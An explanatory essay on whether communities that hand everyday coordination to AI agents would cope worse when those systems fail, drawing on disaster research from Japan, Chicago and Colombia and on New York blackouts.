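# Does heavy reliance on AI weaken a society's ability to cope when systems fail?

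## The claim and the terms it uses

A community's resilience is its ability to keep essential functions going through a shock and to restore the rest afterwards. Disaster researchers find that much of it depends on relationships among residents and between residents and officials. In the past few years, people have begun handing some of the small interactions that maintain these relationships to artificial intelligence (AI), such as booking, reminding, swapping shifts and arranging lifts. Some writers on technology argue that a society that relies heavily on AI in this way will cope badly when the AI stops working. Others think the danger is small, or expect AI to protect people far more than it weakens them.

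An imaginary town of 20,000 people illustrates the worry. AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf as well as answering questions, make most of the arrangements there. The pharmacy's agent settles delivery times with the customers' agents. The home-care company's agent decides which carer visits whom and in what order, and tells families when a carer is running late. The doctors' surgery no longer has a receptionist. The agents go down one Tuesday morning and stay down until Friday.

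The claim is that after years of leaving AI to organise services, a society is less likely to cope when the AI fails. Suppose the AI that schedules a town's home care visits stops working. The town still has its carers, medicines, cars and fuel, but the carers can no longer look up who needs what and when. If the town copes, a carer rings a colleague who remembers most of the round, and a neighbour with a spare key checks on an old man. If it doesn't, the carer has no colleague's number, none of the neighbours has ever spoken to the old man, and he misses three days of tablets.

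### Four links

Put as a chain, the claim runs like this:

1. AI takes over everyday coordination: who does what, when and with whom.
2. People's ties and skills thin out for want of use.
3. A large failure occurs, too wide and too long for people to wait it out or switch to another service.
4. People cope worse than they otherwise would have.

All four steps have to hold, and nobody has tested them together. Even if each step is plausible, the whole claim can be unlikely. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. The steps also affect each other. When a whole town uses the same two or three suppliers, a fault at one of them does more damage, so the takeover of coordination makes failures larger as well as leaving people out of practice.

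The claim that AI is taking over coordination would be false if people went on using AI mostly to write, look things up and do their jobs, and still rang each other to arrange lifts and shifts. It would also be false if older software had already replaced those conversations. Many clinics moved their bookings onto web forms long before anyone had an AI agent, so an agent that fills in the form replaces some typing, because patients had already stopped talking to the receptionist.

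Social ties would not weaken if people spent the hours they saved with each other, or if the contacts that AI replaces had never provided any help. People don't make friends by ringing the dentist's front desk twice a year, though they might by working out a rota with other volunteers. Losing skills would not matter much if people regained them within hours, as an adult who has not cycled for ten years can ride again after wobbling for a minute.

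The large failure would not happen if outages stayed short, or if they affected one supplier at a time while its rivals kept running. The second condition looks less likely to hold since several chatbots went down together in September 2026.

"Coping worse" is the hardest part of the claim to define because it needs a comparison. The fairer one covers every shock a town meets in, say, twenty years, including outages but also floods, heatwaves and epidemics in which AI may be working and helping. Comparing only agent outages would favour a town that had never adopted agents, but few people oppose electricity because a village without it has no blackouts. If AI prevents more harm in the other shocks than it causes in outages, the claim fails as an overall judgement of AI, even if every outage is miserable. A narrower comparison, with a town that uses agents just as much but has kept its people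 in practice at working without them, bears on how to use AI. It could favour the practised town even where the wider comparison favours AI.

The claim is that after enough years of heavy reliance on AI, people would be less able to improvise when systems fail, even if they had backups such as printed lists. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that people depend on those systems. For example, a town full of warm neighbours will still do badly in an outage if nobody has a copy of the care round, because the neighbours won't know whose door to knock on. That is dependence, and a printed list fixes it.

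### Resilience, ties and spares

*The Primacy of Social Capital for Community Resilience*, from the UNC School of Government, gives two definitions of community resilience. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines it as a community's lasting ability to use what it has to respond to, withstand and recover from adversity. Magis (2010) also requires that the community thrive amid change and surprise. RAND's definition is enough for an outage. A village shop that sells bread by torchlight and records debts in an exercise book is keeping an essential function going, even if the streetlights stay off until the following week.

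Social ties are the relationships through which people get help, information or company. Social capital consists of networks of these ties, along with the norms and trust that make it easier for a community to act together. On a street with social capital, people know who owns a ladder, feel free to ask for it, and bring it back.

Researchers commonly sort ties into three kinds, a scheme that the UNC School of Government takes from a 2015 article by Aldrich and Meyer. Bonding ties join people who are close and mostly alike, such as you and the sister who takes you in when your boiler breaks. Bridging ties are looser and cross social groups, such as your tie to a man in your choir who is thirty years older, lives across town and owns a generator. Linking ties connect ordinary residents with people in authority, such as a councillor whose mobile number they have or a district nurse with whom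 they are on first-name terms.

The distinction matters because having more of one kind of tie is not always better. The same School of Government page summarises a 2022 review by Carmen and colleagues, who found that bonding ties helped households through crises, but that communities with strong bonding and little bridging could be slow to see that something had to change. Communities that quarrelled over how to share out aid also lost bridging and linking ties for years. The claim that AI weakens ties is therefore too vague to test. An AI agent that takes over calls to surgeries, shops and fellow volunteers would presumably weaken bridging and linking ties long before bonding ties, such as those between sisters. A chatbot that somebody confides in every evening might weaken bonding ties first.

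An outage is a period when a service is unavailable, such as when a bank's app will not open, and it is easy to notice. Engineers use the term "silent failure" for a fault that goes unnoticed because the system keeps running. For example, a care-planning agent might drop one patient from its list, and weeks may pass before anyone finds the mistake.

Redundancy means spare capacity, or a second way of doing a job, kept for when the first way fails. A car's spare wheel is redundancy, and so is a spare key left with a neighbour. Redundancy takes money or effort to maintain and looks like waste when nothing has gone wrong. Much of a town's redundancy is knowledge that appears in no budget, such as a retired carer's memory of the round or a pharmacist's knowledge of which customers live alone. An efficiency drive can remove this knowledge without anyone having decided to.

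Each of these terms can apply to the machine or to the people around it, and may be true of one but not the other. A firm that runs its agent from several data centres, so that customers won't notice if one burns down, has made its service resilient. This does not help the town manage without the service, and may make it slightly less able to. If agents failed for an hour every month, the care company would keep a paper copy of the round and the carers would know how to use it. If agents failed once in fifteen years, the paper copy would be long out of date and the people who knew the work would have retired. Nobody should want monthly failures, but reliable systems give people less practice at coping without them, so that practice has to come from somewhere else.

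Trouble can also start outside the AI system. Sherwin (2026), a former principal engineer at the online retailer Farfetch, gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It affected so many of Waymo's driverless cars, in such unforeseen ways, that traffic came to a standstill. Power cuts are an old problem, but Sherwin says this one involved something new, a dependency that the public could not see until it failed.

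### How far reliance has gone

Use of AI has grown very fast. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the company's developer conference in October 2025 that its chatbot ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million. CTV News put the number at 900 million in late February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September, roughly one person in seven worldwide. The latest count may include products other than ChatGPT, so it may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones.

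These figures count everyone who was active at least once in a week, so someone who asked for a pancake recipe counts the same as someone who has given an AI access to their calendar, inbox and bank card. Depth of use is the right thing to ask about. OpenAI has said that people use its models "more deeply" as they gain confidence, but a company's remark about its own customers is weak evidence.

Personal agents are closer to what the claim describes. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to subscribers paying $20, and to Europe, on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without a prompt for each step, within the access the user has given them. They compete with Meta's assistant Muse and one from the startup Instinct.

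OpenAI suggests everyday jobs for dots, such as catching a rise in the internet bill, watching for flats to rent, or starting a refund request once the user approves. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which closely resembles the imaginary town, the agent notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event that the user is organising and helps to rearrange the shifts. Rearranging shifts is a chore, but it is also how the organiser learns who has a van, who can't do evenings because of a sick parent, and who always says yes. Whether people lose that knowledge when the agent does the asking, or simply pick it up at the event itself, is an open question, and OpenAI's advertising is not evidence either way. The figures above don't show how many subscribers use an agent for this kind of task. As of December 2026, agents have begun to take over coordination,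 but nobody has published a good measure of how much they do.

### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Much of the argument appears in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), a collection of essays from Elon University in the United States. The university's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 experts to respond between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Fewer than one in ten did, with 386 answering at least part of the survey and 251 of those giving written responses. Anderson and Rainie say the sample was neither random nor scientific. The results are a useful record of what some well-informed people think, but they are not evidence that what those people describe is happening.

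Of those who took part, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and in key social systems within ten years or less. Asked how resilient people would be to such change, 45% said "a little" or "not at all", and about half said somewhat to very resilient. This question concerned how people will adjust to widespread AI, so the 45% does not directly support the claim, which is about coping when systems fail. A person could be good at adjusting to AI and bad at coping with an outage, or the reverse.

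Sherwin's essay in the collection comes closest to stating the whole argument. He expects people to rely too much on glitch-prone systems that they can neither fix nor understand. He also expects loneliness to worsen as digital exchanges replace relationships and people grow more nervous of approaching each other. His remedy is modelled on the "chaos game day", when software teams set staff and machines difficult challenges to find their weaknesses. He would set people similar challenges, and cites the Dutch summer custom of leaving groups of children in a forest to find their own way back.

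Other contributors each address one part of the argument. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, Anina Schwarzenbach, a sociologist at the University of Bern, lists over-reliance and skill loss among the new vulnerabilities, and peer networks among the things that buffer people against digital strain. In the same chapter, Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University worries about people who believe they can write but have lost the ability and depend on the tool. If Diakopoulos is right, people will overestimate how well they would manage without AI when asked.

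Several essayists think AI can both strengthen and weaken resilience. Tauchnitz (2026), an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, separates "adaptive" resilience, staying functional under pressure, from "agency-based" resilience, the capacity to judge and change the conditions one is adapting to. AI may well strengthen the adaptive kind, she writes, by easing mental load and helping institutions anticipate and manage crises. She fears that people will then calmly put up with surveillance and automated decisions they ought to resist. This is nearly the reverse of the claim, since the people she worries about cope too well. But they are coping while the AI still works, and her argument leaves open how they would cope without it, as in the imaginary town on the Wednesday.

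Fernando Barrio, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the effect depends on whether AI strengthens cooperation or replaces it. He adds that where public institutions are weak, people will turn to AI because no human alternative is available, a point the claim's supporters tend to miss. For these people, there may be little human support left for AI to displace. An old man whom nobody visits does not lose a visitor when he starts talking to a chatbot, though the chatbot may make it easier for others to keep staying away.

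The outright optimists base their case on history and on what AI already does. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, thinks people are so remarkably good at coping that they will rise to this challenge as they have to earlier ones. David Vivancos, who runs the Madrid company MindBigData.com, argues against resisting AI on the grounds that even a hermit in the wilderness will benefit from AI weather forecasts and AI-coordinated emergency services. This is a fair argument about benefits, but it also implies that the hermit depends on AI and so has a stake in what the rescuers can do without it.

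Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, doubts the first step of the argument, that society will adopt AI on a large scale. He argues that the companies selling AI benefit from the story that it will inevitably transform society, and that people remain free to decide "whether, when, where and how" to use it. The growth in users since he wrote makes mass adoption hard to dispute. But he is still right that organizations can choose how they use AI. For example, a care company that buys an agent can keep a receptionist.

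Unlike most of the essayists, Marine Collins Ragnet of New York University draws on fieldwork, which she did in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. She saw traditional authorities set the rules for collecting voice data, women's health committees decide who could see a system's outputs, and village courts settle disputes about the technology. In those places AI was introduced through existing relationships and gave the committees and courts new work. She describes the cases briefly, without counts or a comparison group, and notes that a community needs some bargaining power before it can set terms.

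## How neighbours, acquaintances and officials help people survive and recover from disasters

Nearly all the evidence that relationships help people through a crisis comes from natural disasters such as tsunamis, floods, earthquakes and heatwaves. Most researchers in the field think that relationships do help. Zhao, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *How does social capital facilitate community disaster resilience?*, reviewed 24 studies and found five ways this happens: people learn about the danger from one another, act together, prepare, pass on news, and feel that they ought to help. Because the review excluded papers that studied only the harm social capital can do, some of the agreement among its studies was guaranteed, and it cannot show how often relationships make things worse.

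The help people need changes as a disaster goes on. In the first hours, they need someone to check on them or do heavy lifting. In the following weeks, they need a spare room, a loan, or someone to mind the children. During rebuilding, which can take years, they need a group that officials will listen to.

### Warning and rescue in the first hours

On 18 May 2015 a flash flood killed 104 people in Salgar, a coffee-growing municipality in Colombia. On 31 March 2017 another killed 335 in the city of Mocoa, in the south of the country. Duque Monsalve, Valencia Londoño and colleagues (2026), in *Social capital and community resilience in disaster contexts*, carried out 96 interviews and 10 focus groups in these two places and in La Primavera, a riverside settlement of about 300 families that has so far escaped a major disaster. Neither Salgar nor Mocoa had sirens when its flood came. The warning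 that worked best was neighbours telling each other, at the door or on WhatsApp. (So even this warning travelled partly over a company's servers.)

Mocoa and Salgar both got sirens afterwards. Mocoa's went off during a flood in 2018 and helped prevent further damage, but soon stopped working. The municipality had declined to take over the system, which already needed costly maintenance. In Salgar, residents described downpours that should have set off the alarm but didn't. People there now walk down to the river to check for themselves, which they can do because they know what it should look like. Some worry most when it rains hard and the water doesn't rise, since that may mean something upstream is damming it.

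The tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 killed more than 18,400 people. The first wave reached the coast of Tohoku, the country's north-eastern region, about 40 minutes after the earthquake. People who were fit and knew what was coming could get to high ground in that time, but others needed help. Ye and Aldrich, in *Substitute or Complement?*, describe neighbours, relatives and volunteer firefighters going into homes and hospital rooms and carrying people out on their backs or on mopeds.

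If this kind of rescue made a difference, places with stronger ties should have lost fewer people. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich, who wrote or co-wrote much of the research on this subject, tested the idea with the economist Yasuyuki Sawada. *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami* (Aldrich and Sawada, 2015) compared 133 municipalities along the Pacific side of Tohoku, where the share of residents who died ranged from zero to 10%. The height of the wave, the municipality's social capital and its support for the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the time since the 1950s, all mattered.

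Because no census records how well people know their neighbours, Aldrich and Sawada used the local crime rate as a stand-in, counting less crime as more social capital. A low crime rate may well mean that people look out for one another, but it may also mean that a place is small and remote, with many elderly residents, or that people don't report minor crimes. A whole municipality is also a large unit for studying whether neighbours checked on each other.

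Ye and Aldrich studied all 561 neighbourhoods that the water reached, a finer level of detail, with an average of about 1,360 residents each. They dropped the crime rate and built an index from the number of non-profit organisations, community centres and public facilities (gyms, libraries, gardens) per 1,000 people. On average, 2.3% of a neighbourhood's residents died. Each extra point on the index, a little less than one standard deviation, was associated with a death rate 0.26 percentage points lower, after adjusting for factors including the height of the wave and the distance to the nearest mountain.

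The effect was modest and concentrated among people who were badly placed to escape. In neighbourhoods with less education and lower-status jobs, an extra point on the index went with a further fall of about 0.7 percentage points. Better-off neighbourhoods saw no drop. Ye and Aldrich found a benefit of about half a percentage point among people aged 65 and over, and none among younger people. This fits the explanation that neighbours helped with rescues, since healthy younger adults can usually escape without help.

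The index, though, counts places and organisations where ties might form, and nobody asked residents whom they knew. It is also very sensitive to population size. The highest figure for community centres, about 45 per 1,000 people, comes from a hamlet of 22 people with one centre. A community centre might also save lives simply by being a solid building to shelter in, whether or not anyone had made friends there.

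Seven months before the tsunami, researchers happened to survey individual residents of Iwanuma, a city on the same coast, about their friendships. Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, followed 860 residents aged 65 or over in the flooded district, 33 of whom died on the day of the disaster. The death rate was 3.2% both among those who met friends and among those who did not. After adjustment for age, health and distance from the sea, people who met friends had about twice the risk of dying, but with so few deaths the true figure could be anywhere from half to eight times the risk. The study therefore gives no evidence that having friends saved people that day. Living within 500 metres of the shore multiplied the odds of death more than twentyfold compared with living two kilometres inland.

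Living with family may even have put people in more danger. One of the 68 people who lived alone died, compared with four of the 59 who lived with a parent. Everyone in the survey was at least 65, so those parents must have been very old. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but Aida and colleagues think some people may have died because they stayed to help a relative or were waiting for help themselves. They add that people like to leave together, so families can lose time waiting for everyone to be ready. Many residents were also used to false alarms. A year earlier, the authorities had issued their highest alert, but the sea had not reached the land.

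The findings for Iwanuma and for the whole coast can both be true, because neighbours who go back for each other help the bedridden but put themselves at greater risk. Isolated people also benefit if the neighbours who check the street knock at every door. A survey of individuals would miss much of this because it measures whether people were saved by their own friends.

Even when people have days to decide whether to flee a hurricane, close ties can keep them at home. Danaë Metaxa-Kakavouli, Paige Maas and Aldrich (2018) studied evacuation during hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria using anonymised data on more than 1.5 million Facebook users. People with more ties to acquaintances in other groups (bridging ties) and to people in authority (linking ties) were more likely to leave. People whose ties were mostly to others like themselves (bonding ties) were less likely to leave. Staying can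 seem sensible when everyone you trust lives nearby and is staying too. Facebook connections are a rough guide to real ones, but the study observed where people went instead of relying on their memories.

### The Chicago heatwave

In mid-July 1995 the temperature in Chicago reached 41°C, and more than 700 people died. Many of them were old, and most could have lived if someone had moved them to a cool room. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg investigated why some parts of the city lost so many more people than others. His book *Heat Wave* is still the best-known argument that active street life can save lives.

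Klinenberg compared two adjoining districts on Chicago's West Side. *Hot in the City*, Healy's (2005) review of his book, reports 19 deaths in North Lawndale (40 per 100,000 residents) and three in Little Village (4 per 100,000). The districts were similar in the statistics that officials use to predict heat deaths, such as the numbers of old people who were poor or lived alone. But North Lawndale had lost businesses and residents for decades, and older people there were afraid to go out. In Little Village, Klinenberg told PBS, it was impossible to find an empty lot, and there were street vendors and shops everywhere. An old woman there could walk to an air-conditioned shop and was used to doing so.

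North Lawndale was mostly Black and Little Village mostly Latino, but Klinenberg rejected some people's explanation that Little Village fared better because Latino families took better care of their elders. Many of the old people who lived alone in Little Village were white residents who had stayed as the district changed, and they had survived too. He also found a contrast between two districts that were alike in ethnicity. According to CNU's *Safety and community*, Englewood and Auburn-Gresham are adjacent, poor and predominantly Black, yet Englewood lost 33 people per 100,000, while Auburn-Gresham, which had kept its small shops, lost three.

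Christopher Browning and colleagues tested the idea statistically in 2006 and found higher death rates where businesses were run down and tended to be bars and liquor stores. In *How neighborhood affluence affects heat wave deaths* (2011), Legally Sociable criticised newspapers for reporting the finding about shops but missing the larger effect of neighbourhood affluence. The two are linked, because businesses such as chemists are unlikely to open where people can't afford to buy much.

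The sharpest criticism came from another sociologist, Mitchell Duneier, who went to the districts and asked about the people who had died there. He accused Klinenberg of an ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about the area they live in. Even if many old people in North Lawndale were too frightened to leave their flats, the 19 people who died there may not have been among them. Klinenberg replied that Duneier had collected hearsay about the dead years after the event, and that his account blamed the victims.

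Duneier's point of logic holds even if his interviews were poor. The numbers are small, so a few individual misfortunes could explain much of the gap between nineteen deaths and three. The second pair of districts makes chance a less convincing explanation. Neither pair shows whether people in the livelier districts survived because somebody knew them or because they had somewhere cool to go. If cool shops protected them, a lonely man who visited one every morning was as safe as a popular one.

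### Informal insurance in the first weeks

Once the danger has passed, people need a place to sleep, food and cash. Relatives and neighbours help those in trouble, on the usually unspoken understanding that they will get the same help when they need it. Economists call this informal insurance. The help can arrive the same evening because no one has to draw up a policy or assess a claim.

Duque Monsalve and colleagues heard many examples of people helping each other after disasters in Colombia. In Salgar and Mocoa, relatives took in families who had lost their houses, and neighbours shared food and clothes. One survivor in Mocoa told them how a man had fitted out the whole kitchen, including the stove and gas pipe. In La Primavera, where residents have no legal title to their land and cannot claim state compensation, neighbours do nearly all the repair work after each flood. They put people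 up, clear out the mud, lend money for bills and help to rebuild. Most of these families had fled violence elsewhere in Colombia, and those who arrived first gave mattresses and food to those who came later.

Concern Worldwide's *A review of evidence of the impact of social capital on resilience* (2025), which draws on 194 journal articles and 66 reports by aid organisations, concludes that bonding ties within a community help, but mostly in the first response, and that neighbours may have nothing to spare when a crisis hits everyone. Village savings groups are the best-documented example of informal insurance. They get members through an illness or a bad month, but may be too small to cover the losses from a flood. They also rely on existing trust, and do much less to create it where it is weak. After the Colombian floods, some of the help that mattered came from relatives, friends and businesses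 elsewhere in the country who had not been flooded.

Evidence from Australia suggests that friends and family help people emotionally after a disaster more than financially. *Resilience in the Wake of Disaster* (Budría, Betancourt-Odio and Fonseca, 2025) used a national survey that followed 25,908 people between 2009 and 2021. It compared how people's answers changed after a flood, bushfire or cyclone damaged their home with how other people's answers changed over the same years. Psychological distress rose by 0.476 points on a ten-point scale in the year of the disaster. For people with a support score one standard deviation above the average, the rise was 0.191 points smaller, a reduction of about two-fifths. Some of this protection was still detectable more than six years later. People's satisfaction with their finances also fell, and support made no detectable difference to that fall.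 Budría and colleagues infer that friends and family mostly provided comfort. Australia has household insurance and government disaster payments, so the finding may not apply to La Primavera, where people can borrow only from neighbours.

The help also misses some people. In Mocoa, people looked for their own families first, which residents considered normal, so anyone without family nearby had to wait. A relief worker in Salgar spoke of "momentary solidarity" because the generosity had faded within months. In both places, some people used the confusion to steal.

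Close ties also had a cost in Salgar. In the worst-hit areas, related families had lived side by side for years, so the flood killed many people from the same families. One participant had lost 11 relatives. Neighbours who would normally have comforted a bereaved family were in mourning themselves, and Duque Monsalve and colleagues found the deepest and longest-lasting distress in this town. Many survivors also coped by not talking about what had happened, which the researchers trace partly to years of armed conflict in the region.

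### Joint action and pressure on officials during rebuilding

In *Building Resilience* (2012), Aldrich compares recovery in the Japanese cities of Tokyo and Kobe after earthquakes in 1923 and 1995, in villages in southern India after the 2004 tsunami, and in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He argues that the strength of a community's ties predicts its recovery better than the amount of damage, its wealth or the aid it gets. In Kobe, residents of the Mano district had organised for decades to deal with factory pollution, and when the earthquake started fires they formed bucket chains. In another district, Mikura, people stood and watched their houses burn. Ye and Aldrich also cite work on Kobe in which poor and middle-class communities that had built group ties beforehand acted together under stress.

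Aldrich also compared Kobe's nine wards. Wards where residents had set up more non-profit organisations per resident regained residents faster. Nine wards is a very small sample, and the cause may run partly the other way, because a ward that is filling up again is a better place to start a non-profit. Aldrich also found that strong ties can harm outsiders. In India, village councils that organised aid efficiently for their own members left out low-caste families, and in New Orleans, well-organised neighbourhoods used their influence to keep out trailer parks for people the storm had made homeless.

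Residents can do only part of the recovery by organising among themselves, because roads, permits and money come from the government. In 2010 a tsunami struck the coast of Chile, where organisations of small-scale fishers already managed their fishing grounds jointly with the state. *Social capital in post-disaster recovery trajectories* followed these organisations through the recovery. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which suits a small number of cases and looks for combinations of conditions that go with good or bad outcomes. Organisations recovered well only where their linking ties, meaning their contacts with people in authority, stayed level or grew. Those that recovered poorly all had low or shrinking linking ties. Damage and remoteness also mattered, and could strengthen or weaken the effect of these ties. The fishers had built up the contacts while arguing about fishing,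 not to prepare for disasters.

The floods in Salgar and Mocoa, two Colombian towns, allow a similar comparison. Salgar is in Antioquia, one of the richest and most powerful parts of Colombia, and is close to Medellín, the country's second city. Within 22 months of the flood, 309 families there had new homes. Mocoa had stronger local leaders. Its residents protested and filed complaints, stopped some irregular contracts, got 400 excluded families put back on the housing list and won higher rent subsidies by demonstrating. But the government delivered only 300 of the 1,200 planned houses, and 900 families are still without one. Mocoa's flood was much bigger, so the comparison is imperfect, but access to responsive officials seems to have helped Salgar more than extensive organising helped Mocoa.

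People without such contacts before a disaster often end up further behind. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, Karki, Matthewman and Grayman (2022), in *From goods to goats*, interviewed 46 people, most of them survivors from low-caste and marginalised ethnic groups. The aid met real needs, but the schemes to help people earn a living, especially those for starting businesses, did little for the poorest, and some widened the gap between rich and poor. Karki and colleagues argue more generally that social capital rests on exclusion, since only some people are trusted and allowed to belong.

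Rebuilding can also break social ties. The new estates in Salgar and Mocoa separated old neighbours and had fewer places to meet. One resident of Salgar complained that "you no longer know whether to greet your neighbor or not". Iwanuma's officials tried to avoid this by moving most survivors into shelters and temporary housing with their old neighbours.

The Iwanuma researchers asked people the same questions before the tsunami and two and a half years after it, so they could see how people's ties had changed. In *Neighborhood Ties Reduced Depressive Symptoms in Older Disaster Survivors*, Sasaki, Tsuji and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 3,111 people aged 65 or over. They counted people as having neighbourhood ties if they often stopped to chat or swapped help and household goods, and as having none if they did no more than greet their neighbours. The 257 people who had gained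 ties by the second survey scored 0.39 points better on a 15-point depression scale than those who had none in either survey. For comparison, falling into money trouble worsened scores by 0.68 points.

A few chats with neighbours may therefore offset more than half the effect of financial difficulty, though both effects are small. People who had no neighbourhood ties at either time hardly changed, with an average score of 2.19 before the tsunami and 2.12 after it. The average for the 336 people who had ties and then lost them rose from 2.93 to 3.19. On these figures, losing ties may be worse than never having had them, which matters for the claim about AI because that claim is about a loss.

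Friendship was also associated with survival in the years after the tsunami. Another 95 of Aida and colleagues' 860 participants died in the following three years, and those who met friends died at a little under half the rate of those who didn't, after adjustment for age, disability, illness and habits such as smoking.

### How much of this do ties cause?

People with many friends tend to be healthier, richer and more settled than people with few, which would help them in a disaster anyway. If researchers don't allow for these differences, they will overstate how much friendship helps.

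In Iwanuma, 37% of the people who met no friends died over the three years, against 7.4% of those who met some. Adjustment reduced this fivefold difference to about twofold. Much of the raw gap arose because people who are very old and ill don't go out to see friends. Some of the remaining gap may have the same cause, because researchers can only adjust for the illnesses covered by the survey.

Differences in wealth are a weaker explanation for these findings than they first seem. Both districts in each Chicago pair were poor, and in Tohoku the benefit appeared only in the poorer neighbourhoods. If the index of community centres and non-profits were only a proxy for wealth, one would expect the benefit in better-off neighbourhoods too.

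Ye and Aldrich found that neighbourhoods where more residents had lived in the same place for five years had higher death rates in the tsunami. Residential stability therefore can't explain away the benefit they found from social ties. The result also counts against a simple theory in which long residence builds ties and ties save lives. Perhaps long-standing residents were more reluctant to leave, or remembered more warnings of waves that never arrived.

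The Australian study handles fixed differences between people better than most, since it compares each person with their own earlier answers. But its support score comes from agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I often feel very lonely", and an anxious person may both agree with that and take a flood harder. For people whose homes were damaged, Budría and colleagues used only answers from before the disaster, which rules out the flood, but not temperament, as a cause of the loneliness. The direction of cause is also in doubt in Sasaki and colleagues' study, as they admit, because people whose mood is improving may start chatting to their neighbours.

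The rehousing of survivors after the Japanese tsunami is the closest thing to an experiment. Ye and Aldrich report that the authorities placed some survivors in temporary housing at random and moved others as a group, and that those who moved as a group kept more of their social ties. This is good evidence that an official decision can preserve or destroy ties, but not evidence about who survives a disaster.

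Social ties probably do cause some of the better recovery, mainly by keeping people's spirits up and getting officials to act. The evidence that they save lives on the day of a disaster is weaker. It relies on rough proxies for friendship, and the one study that asked people directly found no benefit.

### When the buildings are still standing

An AI failure would leave roads open and homes intact. Nobody would have to flee, so close ties couldn't keep people from leaving, and neighbours could help without risking their lives. They would also have more to share, because an outage doesn't destroy food and cars as a flood can. Concern Worldwide's warning about neighbours with nothing to spare applies less.

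If AI systems failed, people would mainly run short of information, such as the dose of a medicine that an old man takes. Linking ties would matter here, for instance if his neighbour has the district nurse's own number. Help from further away might also be harder to get if the same supplier's AI agents failed everywhere at once, because people in each town would worry first about their own patients. Colombians in other cities could send supplies to Mocoa because their own cities had not flooded.

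The harm from an outage is also much harder to see than the harm from a flood. Strangers in Salgar brought food because they could see that the houses had gone, but nobody can see from the street that a man has missed two days of tablets. The heatwave is the closest parallel, because many of its victims died behind closed doors while life went on outside. In that kind of emergency, people probably depend more on someone who already knows them, or on shop staff who would notice their absence.

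If systems failed for only a few days, families could look after their own members until service returned, so people without family nearby would be most at risk. A long failure, or one that went unnoticed at first, would call for other kinds of help. When officials in Mocoa botched the count of the flood's victims, many of whom were tenants and displaced people who appeared in few records, residents went round and made their own list. If a care company's AI agent dropped patients without anyone being told, someone would have to make a similar list, and they could do so only if they knew who should be on it.

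## How people coped in blackouts lasting hours, days and months

Blackouts are the nearest precedent for a long AI outage because a service that people use for almost everything stops at once, while their houses stay standing and most people are unhurt. There have also been enough blackouts of different lengths to compare.

### Where electricity and AI differ

A blackout also disables most of the things people would use to cope with it. Phones run out of battery, card payments fail, and many taps and radiators soon stop working. If only AI failed, carers could still phone each other and drive to their patients, whose homes would still be heated. Evidence from blackouts therefore overstates the physical harm an AI outage would cause.

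Evidence from blackouts probably also overstates how readily people would help each other in an AI outage. In a blackout, people can see that the house next door is dark too, so they need no excuse to knock, but an AI outage isn't visible from the street.

People in a blackout keep their knowledge when they lose their tools, so blackouts also cannot show how people would manage without both. A care worker's list of visits may be on a computer that needs electricity, but a person has usually written the list and can remember some of it. If an AI agent has planned every round for five years, there may be nobody who remembers how the visits were organised.

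When a power grid fails, people outside it can send help, which would be harder if an AI supplier failed everywhere at once. But a blackout can also disrupt services beyond the grid. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, the Canary Islands kept their electricity but lost some phone services, and for several hours people there couldn't reach the emergency services. Three villages in Greenland lost phone and internet connections for six hours because their satellite link ran through a cable in mainland Spain.

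### New York in 1965, 1977 and 2003

On 9 November 1965 a fault in Ontario cut off power to about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The blackout hit New York City during the evening rush hour and stranded some 800,000 passengers in the subway. Power was back by morning, and the police recorded very little crime. On 13 July 1977 lightning blacked out the city at about half past nine on a hot night. Before power returned some 25 hours later, people had looted or damaged about 1,600 shops and started about 1,000 fires, and the police had made more than 3,700 arrests. On 14 August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off some 50 million people at ten past four in the afternoon. New York stayed calm, though parts of the city waited 29 hours for power.

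Poverty, which many people blame for the looting in the 1977 blackout, explains where people looted that year better than it explains why they didn't in 2003. In 1977 the city was close to bankruptcy, unemployment was high, and the looting was worst in poor districts such as Bushwick in Brooklyn. But about a fifth of New Yorkers were poor in both the late 1970s and 2003.

The time of day fits the pattern of looting across all three blackouts better than hot weather does. In 1965 and 2003 the power failed while shops were open, so staff were there to lock up. In 1977 most shops were already closed and unstaffed. Heat can't be the whole explanation, because August 2003 was hot too.

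Policing also changed. The city had laid off thousands of officers in 1975. On the night of the 1977 blackout, the police department told off-duty officers to report to the station nearest their homes, which sent many to quiet districts. By 2003 the force was larger and crime was far lower.

Others credit trust, noting that New Yorkers had been through the attacks of 11 September 2001 less than two years before the last blackout. This explanation is the closest to the claim about social ties, but it has the least evidence. It relies on what residents and reporters felt at the time, not on measurements of trust before and after. Three blackouts are too few to choose between these explanations, especially since several conditions changed together.

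Some people can struggle in a blackout even when the city around them is calm. In New York in 2003, people directed traffic, walked home across the bridges together and ate melting ice cream on the pavement. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the same blackout stopped lifts, refrigerators and the pumps that send drinking water up buildings of more than six floors, leaving some people stuck in their flats.

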